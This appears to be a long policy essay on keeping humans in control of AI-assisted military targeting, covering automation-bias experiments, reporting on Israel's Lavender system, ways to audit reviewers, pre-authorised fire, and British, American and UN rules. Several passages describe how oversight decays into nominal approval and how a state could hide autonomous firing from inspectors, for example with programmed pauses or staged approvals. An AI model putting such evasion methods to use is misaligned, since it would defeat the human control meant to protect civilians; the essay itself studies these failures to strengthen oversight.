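Grouping drones has a similar effect. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that people can keep only two or three changing things in mind at once, yet operators in trials controlled 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to them as a single object. An operator who treats 80 drones as one has far fewer decisions to make, but no longer considers what each drone is doing.

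Showing only one option creates a problem that extra time can't solve. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. When software has removed the alternatives, the commander can't weigh them at all. If a lorry visits an ammunition depot on four days and a school on the fifth, and the software shows only the depot, a careful reviewer with an hour to spare will probably still approve the attack.

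Reviewers may also never consider whether an attack is necessary. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't attack everything. A staff could correctly judge each of 1,000 targets lawful without anyone deciding that 1,000 attacks were a good idea. He says this argument is theoretical and still needs evidence.

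The last change, from approving attacks to supervising the machine, can look like a promotion. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of human involvement, from making the decision to having no part in it at the moment of action. In the middle, people oversee the machine and can intervene. A commander whose reviewers reject three proposals in 1,000 may reasonably ask why they have to approve the other 997, and make them supervisors instead. But when supervisors fall behind, attacks that would have waited for their approval go ahead.

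The UK Ministry of Defence wanted automatic alerts that would give people enough time to understand a problem and act. These would help with a damaged sensor or a lost link, but nothing would trigger one when the software is wrong about a target and has high confidence in its answer.

### What experiments show about hurried reviewers

*Hands on the Trigger*, a policy brief by ARI (2026), claims that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because of automation bias and short decision times, but the experiments support a weaker claim.

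Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the 2022 group. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

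Military training may explain the gap, though the study can't prove it. The study also can't isolate the effect of time, because the researchers both cut the time and made the pictures harder to read. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but a reviewer in a headquarters usually has to take the supplier's word for it.

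Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, so a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting good advice.

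In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, varying only the viewing time, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants answered, saw the result from a simulated recognition system that they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials when they had 2 seconds to view the faces and 14.8 per cent when they had 10, a small effect (d = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation).

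When the system was wrong, its advice cut people's accuracy by 44 per cent after a two-second look and 31 per cent after ten seconds. The difference could be due to chance, since the system made only two errors in each condition. Confidence seemed to matter more. People switched to the system's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7 per cent if they had been sure. If a short look leaves reviewers less sure, hurrying them could make them easier to mislead.

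*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, likewise found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that random advice from a robot cut accuracy in simulated decisions by about 20 per cent. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified someone as a civilian than as an enemy, so they resisted bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back.

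Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than other study participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Evidence of it was weak or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Five of the nine studies used online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the result.

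The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, writes that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from software, especially if many civilians might be hurt. More detailed information removed the difference. He warns that this is one study with clear limitations. The study also compares two sources of advice, and people can trust software less than officers while still approving most of what the software proposes.

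*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports Australian experiments on whether to shoot, in which software labelling objects on a screen made no significant difference. The scenes were simple, and participants could trust their own eyes. A reviewer reading a file about someone 50 kilometres away has to rely much more on the software.

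A cadet making ten choices in a 12-minute survey is also in a very different situation from a reviewer ten hours into a shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become worse at catching a machine's mistakes after it has performed well for months.

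### What is known about Lavender

The best-known real case is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to search large databases for suspected fighters and recommend them as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that people approved these recommendations with very little scrutiny. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Cipher Brief's contributor summarises the reporting as showing that junior staff, under extreme pressure to strike quickly, signed off lists they couldn't meaningfully verify.

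The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, they described the system as a database that analysts used to verify already identified targets. They also said that IDF procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. The statement doesn't establish how long these assessments took or whether staff followed the procedures when they were busy.

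Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviewers decided in seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, the reviewers may have been more careful than the first reports suggested, but careful review doesn't help much if the standard is low. When commanders accept an 80 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, a reviewer can apply the rule perfectly and still be wrong about one in five of the men who just meet it.

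Tal Mimran, a specialist in law and military technology, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations in which a team of experts weighed the intelligence, risks, military value and legality of an attack. He was discussing Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, so his account doesn't settle how staff used Lavender.

The number of targets also doesn't show whether a team exists in name only. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier's site, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in about 206 hours. But 100 officers working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each and finish in 37 days.

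It is therefore fairly well established that Lavender recommended people as targets and that humans formally approved them, but how long they took is disputed. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if one officer confirmed a name in 20 seconds and another team later spent much longer assessing the strike. Time-stamped records of both steps would help, but they aren't public. Lavender's design and training data aren't public either, as Qalyoen notes in *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how many errors the reviewers should have caught.

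### What an inspector could measure

An inspector with access to such records would want to know which attacks would have gone differently without the reviewer. Time per decision is easiest to measure, because software can log when someone opens and closes a file, but the average doesn't show how the time was divided. A reviewer who approves 90 files in 12 seconds each and studies ten for 132 seconds each has the same average, 24 seconds, as one who spends 24 seconds on every file. The first reviewer may be doing the better job if those ten are the difficult cases, so the inspector should check whether people slow down for blurred pictures or targets close to homes. Even then, logged time is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because a file may stay open while someone answers the phone, and an officer who has watched a building all morning may need only ten seconds to approve an attack on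 it.

Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that the software is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose one headquarters has software that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers who catch every error. Another has software that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers who catch a tenth of the errors. If neither staff rejects any good proposals, both reject ten in every 1,000, but the second headquarters also approves 90 wrong ones.

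A high rejection rate isn't proof of good judgement either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. If inspectors reward rejections, reviewers can also raise their rate by rejecting proposals at random.

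The inspector should also ask what information the reviewers have that didn't come from the software. A second screen adds little if it shows the same drone video with the same labels. An explanation from the software can help a reviewer spot a weak argument, but it isn't independent information either. Reviewers also need enough expertise to use what they see. The Cipher Brief's contributor describes a Microsoft programme in which "digital escorts" in the United States entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts could see every change but often didn't understand the code.

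Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, wrote for the Modern War Institute that armies rarely pair a machine with someone expert enough to audit it. He compared the problem to a cashier who told his mother that a paperback cost more than $1,000, because that was the price on the screen.

Planting errors is the best way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Hua and colleagues' experiment recorded a person's judgement, showed them the machine's answer, which was sometimes known to be wrong, and then recorded their judgement again. Inspectors could adapt this for a headquarters by slipping false proposals into the normal flow, with a safeguard to stop any real attack. They would need many false proposals because, by the usual rule of thumb, reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 15 per cent of such errors. Catching 60 out of 60 lowers that limit to 5 per cent.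 The inspectors should also include some correct proposals that look strange, or a reviewer could pass the test by rejecting anything unusual.

This test can mislead too. Reviewers who expect it may look harder than usual, and inspectors can only plant errors they have thought of, while an enemy may find others. A false proposal also doesn't show what the software has filtered out. To test that, inspectors would have to add a contradictory report to the original data, such as a sighting of the lorry at the school, and see whether it reaches the reviewer.

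### Why competition favours nominal review

A government that openly removes people from lethal decisions has to change its policy and defend the change to its parliament, its allies and perhaps the courts. A commander can let reviews shrink from two minutes to 12 seconds without changing the official policy or asking anyone's permission. If the rest of the decision cycle takes a minute, this nominal review cuts the whole cycle from 180 seconds to 72 and makes the force 2.5 times as fast. Removing the reviewers would cut the cycle to 60 seconds and make the force three times as fast.

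It may also attract less attention. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that policymakers have given little attention to software that only advises people, because they assume that human judgement survives. A rival is even less likely to notice when that judgement is missing, since it can't see how long an officer looks at a screen. Even a sincere promise to keep people in the loop is weak reassurance, because the officials may not know how little their reviewers do.

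The Cipher Brief's contributor calls nominal review the worst of both options, because it keeps some of the delay and loses the safety. In the example above, the 12 seconds make the cycle a fifth longer and prevent few errors, which gives a hard-pressed commander a reason to drop the review. Nominal review could then soon give way to open delegation. But for anything slower than missile defence, a 12-second delay may be tolerable if it avoids a political fight, and nominal review could last for years.

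### Whether hurried approval still counts for something

Even a hurried reviewer can sometimes stop a disaster. The Cipher Brief's contributor accepts that a quick look can be valuable for catching obvious mistakes, including some that software is bad at recognising. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study had only seconds, yet they rarely followed wrong advice when the picture was clear enough to check. Approval also leaves a record of who gave it. Hawkins writes that commanders' decisions remain their own because the US Army keeps a person in the loop. People who know they will have to answer for an attack may take more care over it.

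But naming someone on a form doesn't prove that they controlled the outcome. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that it makes no sense to hold reviewers solely responsible for decisions they couldn't evaluate, and that more of the responsibility lies with the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who set the system up. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds that Australian doctrine hasn't settled what standard to hold a soldier to when the recommendation comes from AI.

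Responsibility can be shared according to what each person could have known. An investigator could fairly ask a reviewer why she approved an attack on a building marked as a hospital on the map in front of her, but not why she missed an error buried in five months of phone records that she had 12 seconds to consider. The commander who gave four people 1,200 proposals an hour should have to answer for that error.

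## What could keep people in the decision

The measures that could keep people in the decision vary widely in how much they need a rival's consent, and those that need none are mostly design choices. A commander whose four reviewers face 1,200 proposals an hour can have the software search a smaller area, or find more reviewers, without consulting any other country. But a navy that obeys a ban on unsupervised weapons gains little safety unless its rivals obey it too.

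### Approving shots in advance

Pre-authorisation removes the delay at the moment of firing, but whether it keeps the benefit of a human decision depends on the limits set in advance. For example, the captain of a frigate off a hostile coast could let the guns fire at anything that approaches. Or she could approve fire for the next 40 minutes only, and only at objects that come from the direction of the coast, head for the ship, and fly lower than 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second.

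A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second meets all of these conditions, so the ship can fire at once, but an airliner at 10,000 metres does not meet them. A friendly jet flying home low and fast might, so the captain also has to keep friendly pilots out of that sector until the permission ends.

She can estimate how many harmless aircraft would qualify by multiplying the number that come within range each hour by the number of hours, the share of the horizon covered and the share of those aircraft that fit the flight profile. Suppose 50 harmless aircraft come within range each hour, equally often from every direction, and one in 100 flies like a missile.

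| Permission | Calculation | Harmless aircraft expected to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| All directions, four hours | 50 × 4 × 1 × 0.01 | 2 |
| One sixth of the horizon, four hours | 50 × 4 × 1/6 × 0.01 | 0.33 |
| One sixth of the horizon, 40 minutes | 50 × 2/3 × 1/6 × 0.01 | 0.06 |

The tightest permission puts one thirty-sixth as many harmless aircraft at risk as the loosest. But under it, the ship's defenses have to wait for an order before firing at a missile that comes from the open sea or after the 40 minutes are up. The captain can choose the right 40 minutes only if she has some warning, such as the reconnaissance drones that the Houthis sent ahead of their attacks. An enemy who learns the limits can also attack from another direction or at another time.

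An interceptor drone like the Octopus can face more attacking drones than one operator has time to check. A Shahed drone flying at about 50 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cross a zone 20 kilometres deep. An operator who needs a minute to check each drone can approve six interceptions in that time. If 40 arrive together, 34 get through, unless the army can find six more operators. A commander could instead approve attacks on anything flying at 40 to 60 metres a second over that zone between one and four in the morning. If the zone is farmland, most of the debris will land in fields.

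These limits would exclude almost everything harmless over Ukraine, because the country closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, but the same speeds would include many light aircraft over Kent on a summer afternoon. Judging a permission therefore requires knowing what else is likely to be in the sky, as well as how the permission is worded.

### When an earlier decision is delegation under another name

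An earlier decision preserves human judgement if the person deciding already knows the facts that would change her mind, or learns them while she can still withdraw permission. The frigate's captain passes this test because she is unlikely to learn anything that would make her hold fire once a missile is six seconds away. An officer who approves a drone strike on a house in the morning probably fails it if the strike happens in the afternoon, because he doesn't know who will be inside.

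The Russians who sent a drone with no radio to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia couldn't change their minds after launching it, but they could have known beforehand that civilians use petrol stations. The drone therefore carried out a bad human judgement more than it replaced one.

How long a permission lasts matters a great deal. Suppose events that would make the captain change her limits happen at random, about once every ten hours. A 40-minute permission then goes out of date before it ends about 6 per cent of the time, a four-hour permission 33 per cent of the time, and a one-week permission almost always. A captain who can hear about the change and cancel the permission is much better off, but jamming may prevent that for a drone far from its base.

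American policy already contains a version of this idea. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. A drone without a radio can't ask, so it must stop. But the directive doesn't set a maximum area or time, and permission to attack enemy forces anywhere in the Baltic until the war ends would amount to full delegation despite limiting both.

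### Changing the setting back

Variable autonomy lets a captain accept delay when it costs little and avoid it when it costs a lot. She can work out the switching point before the patrol. With the invented detection rates used earlier for radar contacts, human review prevents wrongful attacks on 4.5 per cent of harmless contacts but lets through an extra 9.5 per cent of hostile ones. Suppose she thinks a wrongful attack is four times as bad as a missed threat. If h is the share of contacts that are hostile, she should switch to automatic when:

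0.095 × h > 4 × 0.045 × (1 − h), which means h > 0.65

This leaves out any loss from delay, which would lower the switching point. Even so, it suggests she should keep a person approving each shot until roughly two thirds of the contacts are hostile, a share that is rare outside a massed attack.

Switching back is harder to ensure. A crew under attack has a strong reason to remember the automatic setting, but once the attack is over, nothing forces anyone to turn it off. A permission that lapses unless the captain renews it would deal with this. If renewing it takes her five seconds every 40 minutes, that is 0.2 per cent of her time. The permission could lapse during an attack, so the system should warn her a few minutes before it does.

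### Defences that buy time

A force can also reduce how much it loses when it responds slowly. Suppose an air base has 20 aircraft parked in a row, and one strike could destroy them all. Its commander will be tempted to let the air defences fire at anything unidentified without human review. If the air force spreads the aircraft evenly across five bases, one strike hits four, and if concrete shelters save half of those, it destroys two. Each missed threat then destroys a tenth as many aircraft, so the commander can accept ten times as many missed threats for each wrongful attack that human review prevents.

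Nuclear forces show the same effect on a larger scale. A president whose missiles sit in known silos may have only minutes after a warning to launch them or risk losing them. Missiles on a hidden submarine can survive a first strike, so a government can wait to find out whether the warning was real. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines and always has at least one at sea. Each prime minister also writes sealed instructions for the captains to open if an attack destroys the government, so the decision is made long in advance, but a person still has to carry it out.

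These defences need no treaty and are among the few measures that still help once a rival has delegated. But they are expensive, because each extra base needs its own guards, mechanics and spare parts. Attackers also adapt. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from lorries hit Russian bombers parked in the open at air bases thousands of kilometres apart. Distance didn't protect the bombers, though shelters might have. A rival may also see earlier warning as preparation for an attack, because a radar aircraft that can find incoming missiles can also help to find enemy ships.

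### British rules

National rules discourage militaries from delegating decisions to machines, because an officer who breaks them risks punishment and a government that drops them has to explain why. The UK Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That could be a person supervising in real time or setting limits beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles might have to fire faster than anyone could react. So the rule accommodates the case where the pressure to delegate is strongest. The ministry was firmer about nuclear weapons, which it said would remain under human political control at all times.

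The wording has varied since, and JSP 936, a ministry directive of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight" where American policy has "human judgment", as The Cove points out. "Oversight" sounds more like watching and "judgment" more like deciding, but neither word specifies what a person must do. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, which makes it harder for Parliament to tell whether a weapon breaks the policy.

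The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of autonomy, without abandoning the 2022 policy. It recommended an army in which 20 per cent of the platforms are crewed, 40 per cent are reusable machines and 40 per cent are expendable, such as shells and attack drones. If these shares refer to numbers of systems, each crew would go into battle with four other systems. Operators in the 2016 trials could handle about that many, but only when none needed their full attention. The review also called for the digital targeting web, the network linking sensors to weapons, to be delivered in 2027.

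British policy on human involvement isn't set by an Act of Parliament, so ministers could change it without a vote. International law binds them more firmly, since Britain has to review whether each new weapon is lawful. But the laws of war require attackers to spare civilians and don't clearly require a person to approve each shot. In a war, ministers could reduce human involvement without repealing the policy, by deciding that the context had changed and less was now appropriate.

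### American rules

The American directive, which is more detailed, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not had to put any weapon through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had granted waivers.

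A rival's faster weapons would be an obvious reason to claim urgent need, so the exception could apply in the very situation the objection describes. Congress has made the exception harder to use quietly. The secretary of defence must now report each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and its expected duration, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, mines or systems that aren't weapons. The directive therefore might not apply to a program like Lavender, even if nobody properly checked the program's recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software that selects targets.

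On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to be public. According to a summary of the memorandum in Small Wars Journal (2026), the yearly reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That could mean keeping weapons under officers' control, but it could also mean keeping suppliers from limiting how officers use them, since the memorandum requires agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval.

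Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the haste in a letter to Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then withdraw the right to use the bases, and an enemy might provoke such an accident on purpose. If he is right, a country that delegates decisions to machines unilaterally risks more than the damage from the accident itself, and a rival can increase that risk.

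American officials have also adopted something close to the objection. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In April 2026, the military approved new targeting doctrine, which it didn't release but Bloomberg obtained. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it. It cites the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

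The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true if one describes the present and the other a possible future. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines.

Other changes in 2026 had more effect on how quickly troops get weapons than on what the weapons may do. In a memo on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, and called for legal reviews of the systems within 10 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo did not change the rules for using them. Two days later, he ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks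 to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt's leaders had set near-term deadlines by December. A command can buy and organise autonomous weapons while people approve every shot. But its officers' careers and budgets will depend on autonomy, so they will probably argue for using more of it.

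American rules therefore make delegation slower and more visible, at least to Congress, without forbidding it. ARI proposes a stricter law that would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Field commanders could waive the requirement, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. But a fixed minimum could do harm if commanders treated five seconds as enough for a planned strike, which may need half an hour.

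### What governments have agreed

Agreements can change what each side expects of the other better than national rules can. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. Both governments might well have kept people in charge anyway, because this is the decision where a mistake would do the most harm and where speed matters least to a country whose weapons can survive a first strike. The statement still has some value if it makes either side less suspicious, but it doesn't cover conventional weapons or the software that might be used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

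The UN talks on autonomous weapons are much broader. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners wanted the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations.

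About 100 states at UN talks supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. After talking overnight, delegates agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years on an international instrument. The mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegates objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

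LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although a former minister says Ukraine has tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. A country can use a weapon because its enemy might, and still prefer a rule that binds them both.

The supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it probably still made landmines less acceptable. But a British planner worried about Russian or Chinese machines would get little reassurance from a treaty that neither country had signed.

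The newest talks are between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Neither mentions weapons in the passages on the dialogue. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange he described covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but commits the two governments to less.

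An incident channel could reduce the harm when machines react to each other. If a Chinese drone boat fired on an American one by mistake, a Chinese official could call to explain. The call would take minutes, so it might come too late to stop the first exchange of fire but still prevent a second. However, like a trading halt, the channel would also make it less risky to follow a rival in taking people out of the decision.

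### Checking what a rival allows its machines to do

A broader agreement would need some way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a silo, but a software change could remove human approval as soon as the inspectors left. Reading the software would help only if they knew that every weapon ran the version they had read, and no navy wants to show a rival how its defences choose targets.

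Some physical features give partial evidence of whether humans are in control. A drone with no antenna can't receive an order to stop, so a treaty could require every armed drone to have a working radio link, though the link would only make human control possible. Reaction times offer another clue. If a ship always fires within half a second of detecting a target, nobody is approving the shots. A navy could hide this by programming a ten-second pause. It would lose the speed it wanted, but it could remove the pause when war began.

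Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed in 2013 that weapons instead keep sealed records of what the operator saw and did before each attack. Software would calculate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The government would keep the record secret but give the hash to an international body. If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could open the record and check that it still produced the same hash.

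This would work best with random checks. If a tenth of a country's attacks had gone ahead without human approval, inspectors who opened 20 records at random would have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of those cases. But a matching code proves only that nobody changed the record after it was sealed. A government could stage the approval, or keep some weapons out of the scheme. The record also wouldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target. Checking that would take tests with planted errors. And inspectors would see the records only after the attack, when the side that cheated may already have won.

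Governments could instead agree on rules for conduct that each side can observe without inspecting the other's software. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed that their ships would not manoeuvre dangerously near each other or simulate attacks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who study military technology, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. One such rule might keep armed drone boats at least 20 kilometres from the other side's ships. A boat moving at 15 metres a second would take about 22 minutes to cover that distance, so a captain who saw it break the rule would have time to decide what to do. The rule would help in peacetime and crises, but not once fighting had started.

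### Blinding lasers and submarines

Governments have kept some promises about weapons and broken others. In October 1995, members of the same UN convention agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The technology was ready, and a Chinese company had displayed such a weapon that year. The United States cancelled a laser programme of its own around the same time. Armies kept using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, but there is no good evidence that any army has since routinely blinded soldiers with them.

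The rule on submarines failed almost as soon as war began. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany had all accepted a 1936 protocol that barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning and killed more than 100 people. Its captain apparently mistook the liner for a warship, but within a year Germany had abandoned nearly all restraint around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

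Obeying the submarine protocol required a much greater sacrifice than giving up blinding lasers. An army without the lasers could still shoot at the same soldiers. A submarine that obeyed the protocol lost most of its advantage and might be sunk, because it had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it, fire on it or report its position by radio. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to save. Verification doesn't explain why the protocol failed, since everyone could see that submarines were sinking merchant ships.

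A rule requiring a ship's crew to approve every shot at an incoming missile would resemble the submarine protocol, because a captain who obeyed it could lose the ship. Human control of nuclear launch is closer to the laser ban, at least for countries whose weapons can survive a first strike. Attack drones are harder to classify, because a rule requiring a pilot to confirm each target does little harm when the radio works but could keep most of the drones on the ground under heavy jamming.
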